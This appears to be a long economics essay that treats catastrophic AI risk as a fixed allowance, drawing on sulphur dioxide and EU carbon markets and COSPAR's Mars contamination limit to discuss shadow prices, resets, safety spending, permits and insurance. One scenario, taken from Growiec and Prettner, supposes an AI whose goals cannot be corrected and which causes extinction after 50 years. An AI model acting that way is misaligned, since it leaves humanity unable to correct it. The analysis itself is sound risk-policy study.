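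Companies received 38.1 million allowances in the first phase, used 26.4 million and banked the rest. Forecasts of the bank's final size had ranged from 2 to 15 million allowances. Companies withdrew 2.8 million in 2000 and 2001.

Ellerman and Montero tested whether this was efficient by calculating the bank that would have minimised the programme's total discounted cost. They were surprised to find that the return on allowances was uncorrelated with the stock market. Holding allowances therefore added no risk that an investor couldn't diversify away, so the appropriate discount rate was that of safe government debt, about 3 to 4 percent after inflation. With a rate of 4 percent, and assuming emissions would have grown by 0.65 percent a year without the programme, the calculated bank follows the actual one closely until 1999.

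The fit is good, but it is limited evidence because nobody knows what growth in emissions the companies expected, and several combinations of discount rate and expected growth produce the same bank of allowances. For example, a discount rate of 3.35 percent with expected growth of 1 percent fits the withdrawals in 2000 as well as a rate of 3.8 percent with growth of 1.25 percent. The study shows that companies saved about as much as a sensible planner would have, which is more than anyone has shown for mining.

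### Expected growth and surprises

The price of a sulphur dioxide allowance moved much less smoothly than the bank of unused allowances. Before the programme began, an informed estimate of the price was 250 dollars, and a few early trades took place at 250 to 300. At the first government auction, in March 1993, the price was 131 dollars. It had dropped below 70 by early 1996, and in 2001 it averaged 185. From the auction to 2001, the price grew about 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, which looks like Hotelling's rule, but from the low point it grew nearly 20 percent a year.

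Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, attribute the early fall in allowance prices mainly to mistaken expectations, made worse by investments that companies could not undo. Many companies had installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, because they expected allowances to be expensive. Once built, the scrubbers kept reducing emissions and therefore demand for allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the programme's low cost to railway deregulation, whose effect was also unexpected.

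Ellerman and Montero used simulations to test how much such errors affect the price, varying only the level of emissions that would have occurred without the programme.

| Emissions without the programme | Price in 1995 (dollars per ton) | Allowances banked in 1995 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent higher | 162 | 2.11 |
| As assumed | 107 | 2.09 |
| 20 percent lower | 54 | 2.15 |

A 20 percent error in forecasting emissions changes the allowance price by half but hardly changes how many allowances companies save for later. Saving depends on the difference between the two phases, and higher emissions make compliance harder in both by similar amounts. A planner of AI risk who overestimates the value of all future releases could likewise spread the risk sensibly over the years but set its price far too high throughout.

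Companies also needed time to understand the market. Chen (2018) estimated what coal-dependent power companies believed about the allowance price between 1995 and 2003. The companies underestimated the role of market fundamentals at first, and their beliefs cost them around 10 percent of their profits in the first five years. Over time, their beliefs moved closer to the price's actual behavior. Hitaj and Stocking (2016), in *Market efficiency and the U.S. market for sulfur dioxide allowances*, find a similar pattern in the price itself, which was broadly consistent with an efficient market after the first few years, until a court decision in mid-2008. Boutabba disagrees about those years in *Investigating efficiency in the U.S sulfur dioxide permit market*, which tested whether futures prices gave an unbiased prediction of later prices and concluded that they did not and that traders could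 have profited from the errors.

The 2008 decision struck down a regulation that would have made allowances scarcer by requiring power companies to hand in more of them for each ton of emissions. The large bank of saved allowances, valuable under the expected rules, was suddenly worth much less, even though the number of allowances in it had not changed. Schmalensee and Stavins blame court decisions and the government's responses to them for the collapse of the whole market.

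### The European carbon market

The European Union's market for carbon dioxide allowances opened in 2005 with a pilot phase, and companies could not bank allowances from that phase for use after 2007. The price rose to about 30 euros a tonne by April 2006. Then the first verified emissions figures showed that companies had received more allowances than they needed. By late 2007 a pilot-phase allowance cost a few cents, while contracts for 2008 allowances traded above 20 euros. Without banking, companies could not buy the cheaper allowances to use in 2008, so the two prices stayed far apart, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage in December 2007 as in January 2008.

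Companies have been able to bank allowances without limit since 2008, but this has not produced a smooth price path either. The financial crisis reduced industrial output and left companies with a surplus of about 2 billion allowances, and the price fell below 5 euros in 2013. A 2018 reform strengthened a reserve that withdraws allowances from auctions when the bank is large, and provided for many of those allowances to lapse. The price rose from about 8 euros at the start of 2018 to more than 100 in February 2023, an average increase of over 60 percent a year, but was close to 50 a year later. A 2023 reform doubled the cap's annual rate of decline, to 4.3 percent from 2024 and 4.4 percent from 2028, and cut the cap by a further 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026.

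No reasonable interest rate explains growth of 60 percent a year. Traders in early 2018 did not expect it, or they would have bought allowances right away and driven up the price then. Futures contracts help separate the growth that traders expect from surprises. A company that needs an allowance next year can buy one today and keep it, or agree today on a price for delivery next year. Keeping an allowance costs only the interest on the money, so the futures price should exceed today's price by about the interest rate. For example, at an interest rate of 3 percent, an allowance that costs 70 euros today would cost 72.10 euros for delivery in a year. If a new law then raised the price to 90 euros by the end of that year, the price would have grown by 29 percent, of which traders had expected 3 percentage points.

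The futures price is only weak evidence that a market is using its fixed total of allowances well. Traders can profit from any gap between spot and futures prices without knowing whether allowances are scarce or whether the cap makes sense. Futures prices could therefore stay in line with spot prices even if spot prices were wrong for a decade.

### The dispute over carbon budgets

Economists also disagree about whether a carbon price should follow Hotelling's rule. As in van der Ploeg's model, a price set only to keep emissions within a fixed budget rises at about the discount rate, while a price equal to the damage each tonne does tends to grow with the economy, because a richer world has more to lose.

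The growth rate has a large effect on the price today. If the price will reach 300 dollars a tonne in 30 years, it starts at 166 dollars when it rises at 2 percent a year, 107 dollars at 3.5 percent, and 39 dollars at 7 percent.

Christian Gollier observes in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle* (2024) that many models with a fixed carbon budget produce prices that rise by more than 7 percent a year after inflation, far above the interest rate. He finds that uncertainty justifies only part of this gap. Reducing emissions will probably be most expensive when the economy has grown quickly, since a bigger economy has more emissions to avoid. A saved permit is therefore worth most when people are already well off, so investors demand a higher expected return for holding it. In Gollier's main calibration, the interest rate is about 1 percent and the expected carbon price rises by about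 3.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate in many models.

Critics of the budget approach object that its price starts too low and leaves too many of the emission cuts for later. A tonne emitted in 2030 warms the planet for 20 years longer than one emitted in 2050, but a pure budget counts them equally. In *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy* (2019), Simon Dietz and Frank Venmans argue that older economic models greatly overestimated the delay between emissions and warming. If warming comes quickly, cutting emissions now avoids damage almost at once, so the best carbon price starts relatively high. A low early price also requires later governments to impose very high ones, which they may refuse to do.

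One practical argument for the budget is that a government can agree on a limit without first agreeing on an estimate of climate damage, and those estimates vary enormously. A government can also use both a limit and a damage estimate, since van der Ploeg's price combines them.

The objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because society faces the danger from a unit of risk as soon as it takes that risk. In the earlier example with survival, a point of risk cost 250 billion dollars, of which 200 billion was expected harm, and the full price rose by 2 percent a year. If that continued for ten years and the marginal benefit again had the form A/h, the price would reach 305 billion dollars. A planner who allowed the same total risk but ignored expected harm would let the price rise by 6 percent a year, from 207 billion to 378 billion dollars. Society would then take 57 percent of the risk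 in the first five years instead of 52 percent.

### A stock with no meter and no market

The sulphur dioxide market worked reasonably well under conditions that a risk allowance lacks. Power plants measured their emissions, companies could see the price, and anyone who thought it too low could make money by buying allowances. There were still large errors in the first years, but these conditions allowed companies to discover them. If an official sets the shadow price of AI risk ten percent too low, no trading will reveal the error, and the companies that benefit have no reason to report it.

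Measurement errors would move the price more than discounting does. In the ten-year example with constant benefits, the planner has 0.65 points of the allowance left after three years, at a price of 91 billion dollars per point. If assessors then re-examine the models already in use and find that these have used up 0.2 points more than previously counted, the planner has only 0.45 points left and the price jumps to 132 billion. Discounting at 5 percent would take more than seven years to raise the price that much. If the assessors instead find that they overestimated the risk, the price drops, as it does after an oil discovery.

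The rule therefore describes how the shadow price should be expected to grow between pieces of news. If estimates of AI risk change several times over a decade, the actual shadow price could move as erratically as the price of copper, even if the planner had made no mistake. It would be fairer to judge the planner on forecasts. If officials published the shadow price they expected for each later year, outsiders could check whether those forecasts rose at the discount rate, much as an analyst checks carbon futures.

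The right discount rate is less obvious than the earlier examples suggested. The safe rate was appropriate for sulphur dioxide because the value of an allowance was unrelated to the rest of the economy. AI risk is probably more like carbon, because an additional point of risk would be worth most if AI turned out to be extremely useful, and in that case people would probably be richer too. By Gollier's reasoning, the expected shadow price should then start lower and rise faster than the safe rate alone implies. Adding the 2.5-percentage-point premium from his calibration to the discount rate would lower the starting price in the ten-year example from 79 to 70 billion dollars, a smaller change than a miscount of 0.2 points would cause.

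## Whether the total can stay fixed

The scarcity rent on a unit of AI risk rises at the discount rate only while the allowance binds and keeps its original size. The amount of oil in a deposit is physically fixed, but a government can enlarge a risk allowance by announcing a higher number, and it will be tempted to do so whenever the limit is burdensome.

### How much risk a planner would take without a limit

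An allowance binds only if the benefits of more risk exceed the expected loss of the future. Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a chance of human extinction faster economic growth could justify. In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, a ratio based on the usual US value of a life. The expected loss of life in the first year of use is therefore worth 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

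How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner then uses the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the accepted chance of extinction is 33 percent. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has an upper limit. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent chance.

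An allowance of one percentage point would permit only one year of use, so it binds in all three cases. At the end of that year, another point would still bring 10 percent more consumption. After deducting the expected loss of life, the scarcity rent is worth 3.9 percent of consumption with log utility, 3.3 percent with a risk aversion of 2, and 2.6 percent with a risk aversion of 3. (These rents follow from Jones's equations but are not published results.)

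If the hazard is 2 percent a year, however, a point of risk allows only half a year of growth. The gain is 5 percent and the loss is 6 percent, so a planner who weighs the danger properly never starts using the technology, and the rent is zero. A more dangerous technology can therefore leave the allowance slack.

The acceptable total also depends on how rich people are. Jones points out that poorer people should accept more risk for the sake of growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a risk aversion of 2 and a hazard of 2 percent a year, a planner for Americans would refuse the AI, while a planner for people who consume half as much would use it for over five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. The same global allowance would therefore be slack for the richer country and binding for the poorer one.

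### Two estimates that differ by a factor of thousands

Jones's second model treats the adoption of AI as a single decision. Society can adopt AI, face the whole risk at once and then grow at 10 percent a year, or it can continue to grow at 2 percent without AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) made a similar calculation for AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. The table shows their results for a discount rate of 3 percent and annual growth of 30 percent with such AI and 1.75 percent without it.

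| Model | Risk aversion | Largest one-off risk accepted | Allowance of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1.01 | 35% | Can bind |
| Jones | 2 | 4.9% | Can bind |
| Jones | 3 | 1.9% | Can bind |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality | 2 | 29.0% | Can bind |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality | 3 | 26.5% | Can bind |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | 45% | Can bind |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.5 | 0.28% | Slack, rent is zero |
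| Growiec and Prettner | 2 | 0.001% | Slack, rent is zero |

In the cases marked "can bind" in the table, whether the allowance binds depends on how dangerous the AI is. With a tolerance of 4.9 percent, the allowance rules out an AI with a risk of 3 percent that the planner would otherwise adopt. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the planner adopts the AI and has half the allowance left. If the risk is 6 percent, the planner would reject the AI even without the allowance.

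Lower mortality matters so much because it prevents the same kind of loss that extinction causes. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from more consumption, but a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100 is worth a large risk. Whether the allowance binds may therefore depend more on how much AI improves medicine than on how much it adds to growth.

At a risk aversion of 2, the tolerances of 4.9 and 0.001 percent differ by a factor of about 4,000. Growth and discounting explain little of this gap. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of subsistence and set well-being to zero at that level. Their tolerances imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5 percent of the maximum possible well-being. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six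 in Jones's model.

If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, Growiec and Prettner's calculation gives a tolerance of about 16 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5, up from 0.28 percent. The tolerance would fall to 1 percent only if a year of life were worth about 120 years' consumption. The 0.28 percent is therefore weak evidence that a 1 percent allowance would be slack. But six may be too low for this purpose, because it comes from small risks to individuals. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although the model treats them as equal.

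The date of the catastrophe matters too. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI is well aligned at first, but its goals can't be corrected later and it causes extinction after 50 years. Under the same assumptions that gave 0.28 percent, the planner would accept a 1.2 percent chance of this, slightly more than the allowance. An allowance that covered only catastrophes before 2050 would exclude this danger, so the rules have to charge a release for harm it may do after the period ends.

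### What a point of risk costs each person

A simpler test uses dollars. US policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars. Jones (2025) uses this figure in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

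The 100,000 dollars are the expected harm from a percentage point of risk, so the scarcity rent is positive only if another point would bring each person more than that. In Jones's first model, another point raises consumption of 40,000 dollars by 10 percent for the remaining 40 years of an average adult's life. That gain is worth 160,000 dollars without discounting, which leaves a rent of about 60,000 dollars per person. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the gain from a point is only 80,000 dollars, which is less than the harm, so the rent is zero.

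Spending on safety can also make an allowance slack by reducing the risk below it. In Jones's main calibration, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which by the model's formula reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The same spending would reduce a 1.4 percent risk to about 0.93 percent, just within an allowance of one percentage point. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Nobody has measured how much risk AI safety spending removes, and Jones finds that no spending is worthwhile if the risk is low and the spending ineffective.

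Ordinary economic growth works in the same direction. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner stops using AI once consumption has risen by 57 percent, because the same AI is then no longer worth its danger. Even without advanced AI, growth of 2 percent a year would raise consumption that much in about 23 years. A planner who foresees this should use the allowance before then. If part of it would still be left over, a saved point has no value and the rent is zero from the first day.

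### Survivors have no reason to count past risk

In 2016, an online proposal for "risk contracts" applied the idea of tradable carbon permits to the risk of destroying humanity. Each living person would receive the right to create a one-in-10^15 chance of destroying humanity, and anyone planning a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough rights to cover its risk. With about 7.4 billion people, the total permitted risk would be roughly seven in a million. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world would require the rights of a billion people.

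A critic replied that such a budget replenishes. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying on the way. After getting home safely, that person has a whole life ahead and no reason to treat part of it as spent. If the trip was worth the risk once, it will be worth it again next week. By the same reasoning, a society that has used nine of its ten points of risk and survived faces no more danger from the next release than if it had used none.

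The proposer answered that the account should show the share of possible futures that each action destroys, including futures in which nobody survives to look back. In Russian roulette with six chambers, for example, a player who spins the cylinder before each of six rounds starts with a 33 percent chance of surviving them all. If the player is still alive before the sixth round, the chance of surviving that round is 83 percent. The 33 percent figure is relevant to deciding on a policy of playing six times, and the 83 percent figure to deciding whether to play once more.

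The critic is right about a single planner with good information. Without a limit, such a planner takes risk until its benefit equals the continuation value. Past risk doesn't affect that comparison, but future risk lowers the continuation value, so the planner has already allowed for the danger of repeated gambles. A limit on total risk can therefore only prevent choices that the planner considers worthwhile.

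The scarcity rent is what a planner would gain by breaking the limit. It rises every year along the Hotelling path, so the temptation to enlarge the allowance grows too. A carbon budget has a physical basis, because carbon dioxide emitted last year is still in the air. An allowance of catastrophic risk lacks that basis, because nothing accumulates from a danger that has passed.

With AI, however, the danger from a release may not have passed when the year ends, because of state hazard. Survival is also weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose a regulator thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have a hazard of 2 percent a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that AI is dangerous has fallen only from 50 to 45 percent.

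### What a reset does to the price

Suppose a government accepts the critic's reasoning and resets the allowance every January. In the ten-year example, the planner starts with one point and uses 0.124 points in the first year, while the price rises from 79 to 83 billion dollars per point. The government then sets a new allowance of one point for the next ten years. The price falls back to 79 billion, and the planner again uses 0.124 points. After ten years society has taken 1.24 points of risk instead of one, and after fifty years it has taken 6.2, although the allowance is still a full point at the start of each year.

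If companies expect the government to restore the allowance to one point each January, however much is left, they gain nothing by saving any of it for the next year. The allowance then works as an annual ceiling, and companies will use the whole point every year. With the same benefits as before, the price falls to about 10 billion dollars per point, and society takes on ten points of risk in ten years. The price still rises by 5 percent within each year but drops again in January, so Hotelling's rule holds only between resets.

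The possibility of a reset leads society to take the risk earlier, even if the government never changes the limit. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a reset will make saved points worthless, holders will save only if the price rises by about 15 percent a year until a reset happens. In the ten-year example, the starting price is then 52 billion dollars instead of 79 billion, and society uses 68 percent of the point in the first five years instead of 56 percent. The threat of confiscation has the same effect in van der Ploeg's oil model.

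A change in the allowance need not give companies a reason to rush if nobody can predict its direction. For example, the government could raise the total if researchers discovered that a catastrophe would be less harmful than people thought. Survival can't count as this kind of news, because everyone who attends the next January meeting will have survived. If a rule grants new points for survival, companies can foresee the reset.

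### Why a society might keep to a total anyway

If a well-informed planner has no use for a binding total, the case for one must depend on how actual decisions differ from that planner's.

One difference is the number of decision-makers. Each of a hundred laboratories might accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in return for a large private gain, but together they would create a 9.5 percent chance. The defender of risk contracts gave this as a reason not to rely on each person's own weighing of costs and benefits. A government could also address the problem without setting a total, by charging each laboratory for the expected harm from its risk. But setting that charge requires an agreed value for the future, and these values differ widely in the models above.

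The people who decide whether to deploy AI may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to deploy the most powerful AI to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest little fear of existential risk. In their model, a decision-maker with a risk aversion of 0.7 accepts any risk short of certain extinction. An allowance might therefore hold those in charge of AI to less risk than they would choose, even if the average citizen would stay below it anyway, which gives citizens a good reason to want it.

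People not yet born have no say in either case. If officials value a percentage point of risk at Jones's 100,000 dollars per living person, they leave out everyone who would have lived later. A fixed total can roughly correct for this. Greater concern for the future can either lower or raise the accepted risk. Jones considers an AI that immediately provides unlimited consumption. At a risk aversion of 3, lowering the discount rate reduces the accepted risk from 2.6 to 0.9 percent, so a one-point allowance no longer binds. If the AI also halves mortality, the accepted risk rises to 91 percent, because many more people will enjoy the longer lives.

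A fixed total also protects against exaggerated claims of benefit. Suppose officials approve every release whose claimed benefit exceeds its expected harm, and companies overstate all benefits by half. If the marginal benefit is A/h, society then takes 50 percent more risk than it should. Under a binding allowance, the same exaggeration raises the shadow price by 50 percent but leaves total risk unchanged. This holds only while risk assessments are sound, because companies that can't enlarge the allowance can still argue that their releases use less of it.

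These arguments support a commitment that is hard to undo, such as a treaty or a law that only a large majority can change. They don't show that ten points is better than five or twenty. A total that was far too strict at the start would stay too strict, and the growing rent would give each later government a stronger reason to abandon it.

### The limit on contaminating Mars

Space agencies once tried to keep to a fixed total of this kind. Microbes from Earth might survive on a spacecraft, multiply on Mars and make it impossible to tell whether the planet had life of its own. In 1964 COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, recommended that each spacecraft intended to land have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism.

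In 1969, COSPAR adopted a limit on the total risk of contaminating a planet. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), the risk was to be no more than 1 in 1,000 over the whole "period of biological exploration", the time scientists would need to search for life there. The period was to end in 1988. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* describes the new limit as a tenfold relaxation, but the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to each spacecraft. A 1965 forecast had expected 60 landers, which at the old limit would have created a total risk of 6 in 1,000 if every arriving organism had multiplied.

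COSPAR divided the total among nations, as Meltzer (2011), in *When Biospheres Collide*, reports.

| Country | Share of the total | Chance of contaminating the planet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| Soviet Union | 44% | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| All others together | 12% | 1.2 in 10,000 |

NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, based on the type of mission and the number of similar flights to come. A contractor, Exotech Systems, kept an account of the chance that earlier missions had contaminated the planet. NASA rationed its risk allowance instead of putting a price on it.

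The ledger could be replenished. Each of the two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, at first received a risk allowance of 0.72 in 10,000. NASA later raised their combined share from 1.44 to 2 in 10,000, and Meltzer attributes the increase to the success of earlier Mariner flights. Presumably a spacecraft that had reached its planned path without hitting Mars no longer needed all the risk NASA had set aside for it. Reassigning the unused risk is sensible if the aim is to limit the chance that Mars is contaminated, given current evidence, but it also means that the total risk taken over the period could exceed 1 in 1,000 without breaching the limit. An AI allowance that credited companies for releases without a catastrophe would have the same weakness, and the credits would be larger because a catastrophe would be obvious.

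Keeping within the limit was hard. NASA had to build landers of about 61,000 parts that could survive heat sterilisation, and a Viking manager recalled that the requirements "made every component a brand new development". Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory oversaw tests of more than 40,000 parts of 262 types. Solder could crack, and battery cases leaked. One instrument for analysing Martian soil, part of a 41-million-dollar experiment, developed a leak during the final heating. According to NASA's *Planetary Protection is a “Wicked” Problem* (2017), the assembled landers spent 30 hours in dry heat.

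The Planetary Society's *Viking 1 and 2, NASA’s first Mars landers* puts the cost of the programme at 1.06 billion dollars, including 610 million to develop the landers. The cost of sterilisation is difficult to separate, because engineers had to design heat resistance into the parts from the beginning. The shadow price of NASA's share would be hard to work out for the same reason.

### How the estimates loosened the limit

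The chance of contamination was the product of several factors, including the number of microbes on board, the share that sterilisation left alive, the chance that a microbe would survive the journey and escape from the spacecraft, and the chance that it would then grow on Mars. Estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, and the National Research Council found little scientific basis for them.

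With the total risk fixed, how clean a spacecraft had to be depended on the estimated chance that a microbe released on Mars would grow and spread. Each Viking mission's share of the total was about a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet. In the early 1960s, the NASA scientist L. D. Jaffe had assumed that any released microbe would grow, which would have limited Viking to an average of 0.0001 microbes per landing, or one in every 10,000 landings. Under the same limit, NASA's assumption of a one-in-a-million chance of growth and spreading allowed 100 microbes. A 1970 study by the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, had estimated the chance at 3 in a billion, which would have allowed about 33,000.

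Counting the microbes was also difficult. NASA's standard test grows samples in a laboratory for three days, and methods that depend on growing microbes can miss as many as 99 percent of those present. An AI evaluation can similarly miss dangerous abilities. But errors in the count were small compared with those in the growth estimate. The same could be true of AI, because evaluators can test what a model can do, but the chance that it will cause a catastrophe in use depends on events nobody has observed.

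In 1978 a committee of the National Research Council proposed estimates of the probability of growth as low as one in ten billion for most of the Martian surface, and said it did so reluctantly, because the rules required a number. NASA suggested a different approach in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984, four years before the original period was due to end. The new rules sorted missions by destination and type into categories, each with its own precautions. They removed the limit on the overall probability, as Tennen notes, though some missions still had to calculate parts of it.

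The precautions became weaker. A Viking lander was allowed up to 300,000 heat-resistant spores on its surfaces before sterilisation, and heating then reduced this to about 30. Since the 1990s, landers that don't look for life have only had to meet the limit of 300,000, unless they visit places where microbes from Earth might grow. Under Hotelling's rule, the standard should have become stricter as exploration used up a binding total.

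The space agencies may not have given in to temptation when they dropped the total. After Viking had found Mars to be hostile to life, the National Research Council judged in a 1992 report that the chance of growth was too small to matter. If that was correct, the total was no longer a binding limit. But the council also considered it difficult, if not impossible, to estimate the chance of contamination, so the agencies had no reliable way of knowing whether they were well within the old limit. COSPAR's numbers were scientific self-regulation without the force of law, as Tennen points out, so dropping the total did not require governments to amend a treaty.

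The term "period of biological exploration" survived, but the period's end now depends on when each mission launches. By 2006, NASA was counting 20 and 50 years from each launch. An orbiter that had not undergone special cleaning had to have less than a 1 percent chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years and less than a 5 percent chance in the first 50. Each new orbiter received the same limits, however many others were already circling the planet. If ten such orbiters each had a 5 percent chance of hitting Mars within 50 years of launch, the chance that at least one would hit it would be about 40 percent.

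## What could be observed as a sign of scarcity

Nobody trades units of AI risk, so the scarcity of an allowance has to be inferred from indirect signs. Possible signs include insurance premiums, bond yields and delayed releases, but most of these track the level of danger. The shadow price is the value of the last unit of risk, and it can move in the opposite direction from the level of danger.

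A rise in the danger of AI models does not by itself show whether the shadow price has risen or fallen. If every future model turns out to be twice as dangerous as expected for the same benefits, each point of the allowance permits half as much AI use. With the marginal benefit A/h from the ten-year example, the shadow price stays the same, because halving use doubles the value of the last unit, which offsets its doubled risk. If demand for AI is more responsive, with an elasticity of two, the price falls by 29 percent. With an elasticity of one half, it doubles.

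### The cost of making a release safer

The best sign that doesn't require a market is the amount developers spend to remove risk. Suppose cutting a release's risk from 0.2 to 0.1 points costs 50 million dollars, or 500 million per point. Another release can then use the 0.1 points saved. If risk is worth 800 million dollars per point there, society gains 30 million from the cut. At 300 million per point, it loses 20 million. A planner therefore keeps making releases safer until removing a little more risk costs as much as that risk is worth elsewhere, which is the shadow price.

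Let C_i(a) be what it costs developer i to remove a points of risk, after deducting the expected harm this avoids. On the best path,

C_1′(a_1) = C_2′(a_2) = … = p0 e^(ρt),

where C_i′ is the cost per point of the last small reduction. The costs must be equal across developers for the same reason that the price must grow at the discount rate. If one developer can remove another hundredth of a point for 3 million dollars and a second has just spent 8 million on the same reduction, moving the work to the first saves 5 million and leaves total risk unchanged. Moving work between years gives the growth rate. If the last reduction costs 500 million dollars per point this year, it should cost about 526 million next year at a discount rate of 5 percent.

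The 500 million in this example is an average over the whole cut, and the last part usually costs more than the first. If every halving of the risk costs 50 million dollars, the cost of removing a little more risk rises from 361 million per point at the start of the cut to 721 million at the end. The 721 million is the figure to compare with the shadow price.

Better safety techniques can make a release safer without lowering the shadow price. Suppose the cost of halving the risk drops to 25 million while the shadow price stays at 721 million per point. The planner then cuts the risk to 0.05 points, where the last reduction again costs 721 million per point.

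A developer's decisions can reveal its price of risk even if nobody knows the full cost curve. *Secondary Risk Markets*, an essay on pricing rare disasters, describes a project that could cause a billion dollars of damage, so avoiding each one-in-a-million chance of failure is worth 1,000 dollars. A precaution that costs 5,000 dollars is then worth buying if it removes six of these chances but not if it removes only four. An observer who saw the developer buy a precaution that removed six and refuse one that removed four, at the same cost, would know that its price per one-in-a-million chance lay between 833 and 1,250 dollars.

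An outsider could estimate the cost of some safety measures. The AI Futures Project expects that a limit on risk would encourage companies to use safer algorithms even if they needed ten times as much computing power. If a service now spends 10 million dollars a month on computing, the switch would cost an extra 90 million a month. If it removed 0.01 points of risk a month, the company would be paying 9 billion dollars per point.

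Other costs are harder to assign. A model that reliably stays within its instructions is both safer and easier to sell, so only part of the cost of making it reliable pays for lower risk. Safety research also helps later models, so charging its full cost to one release would overstate the price.

An observer also has to separate scarcity from expected harm. In the earlier example with survival, a point of risk cost 250 billion dollars, of which 50 billion was scarcity rent. Developers on the best path would spend up to 250 billion on safety for each point of risk they removed. If they stopped at 500 million, the most likely explanation would be that they ignored most of the harm to other people. Even without an allowance, developers spend something on safety because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity or want to avoid a disaster, so safety spending alone does not show that a limit binds.

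### Permit prices

If a government issued tradable permits for fractions of a point of risk, as in the proposal for risk contracts, their price would be the closest market measure of the shadow price. But companies would bid according to their own profits, so a model that helped many patients but earned little might lose permits to a more profitable product. With only a few frontier companies, one large buyer could also move the price. And companies that expected the government to enlarge the allowance later would pay less for permits they planned to save.

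Each permit also has to cover a fixed amount of risk. *Secondary Risk Markets* considers a rule under which companies bid for permission to train one of only three AI models a year, and objects that the permits would go to whoever expected to earn the most. Suppose each permit costs 10 billion dollars. A company whose model carries 0.1 points of risk pays 100 billion per point, while one whose model carries 0.4 points pays 25 billion, so the rule favours the more dangerous model. The permit price reflects how profitable companies expect training to be.

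### Insurance premiums

An insurance premium covers the insurer's expected payouts, its expenses, and a margin for uncertainty. At best, it tracks the part of expected harm for which a court would hold the customer liable and the policy would pay.

AI liability policies cover very little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, separate AI liability policies have limits of 2 million to 50 million dollars and cost between a few hundred and several hundred thousand dollars a year. If a 50 million dollar policy has a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim, the insurer's expected payment is 500,000 dollars a year. If the same event would do 100 billion dollars of damage, the expected harm is 1 billion dollars a year, two thousand times as much.

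Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found some insurers selling cover for specific AI failures and others excluding AI from ordinary policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US liability insurers in January 2026. The insurers selling AI products don't publish figures on how claims develop over time, so outsiders can't check whether the premiums match the losses.

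Even the choice of what to insure seems to have little to do with observed harm. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 documented AI incidents, none of which involved model drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes. Seven insurance products cover model drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

Insurers rely on most customers not making claims in the same year. A fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers at once, and Leung and colleagues conclude that customers would not buy insurance at a premium high enough to cover this. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three providers supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments. They write that most of the insurers' exposure is in older policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't include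 a charge for it. A rise in those premiums next year might only mean that insurers had noticed a risk they were already carrying.

AI companies have the same difficulty buying insurance. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

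Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For society-wide disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, with government support for losses above its limit. Their model is American nuclear power, where ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The premium for the first layer would be the same whether the worst accident cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, because the insurer's payment stops at $500 million.

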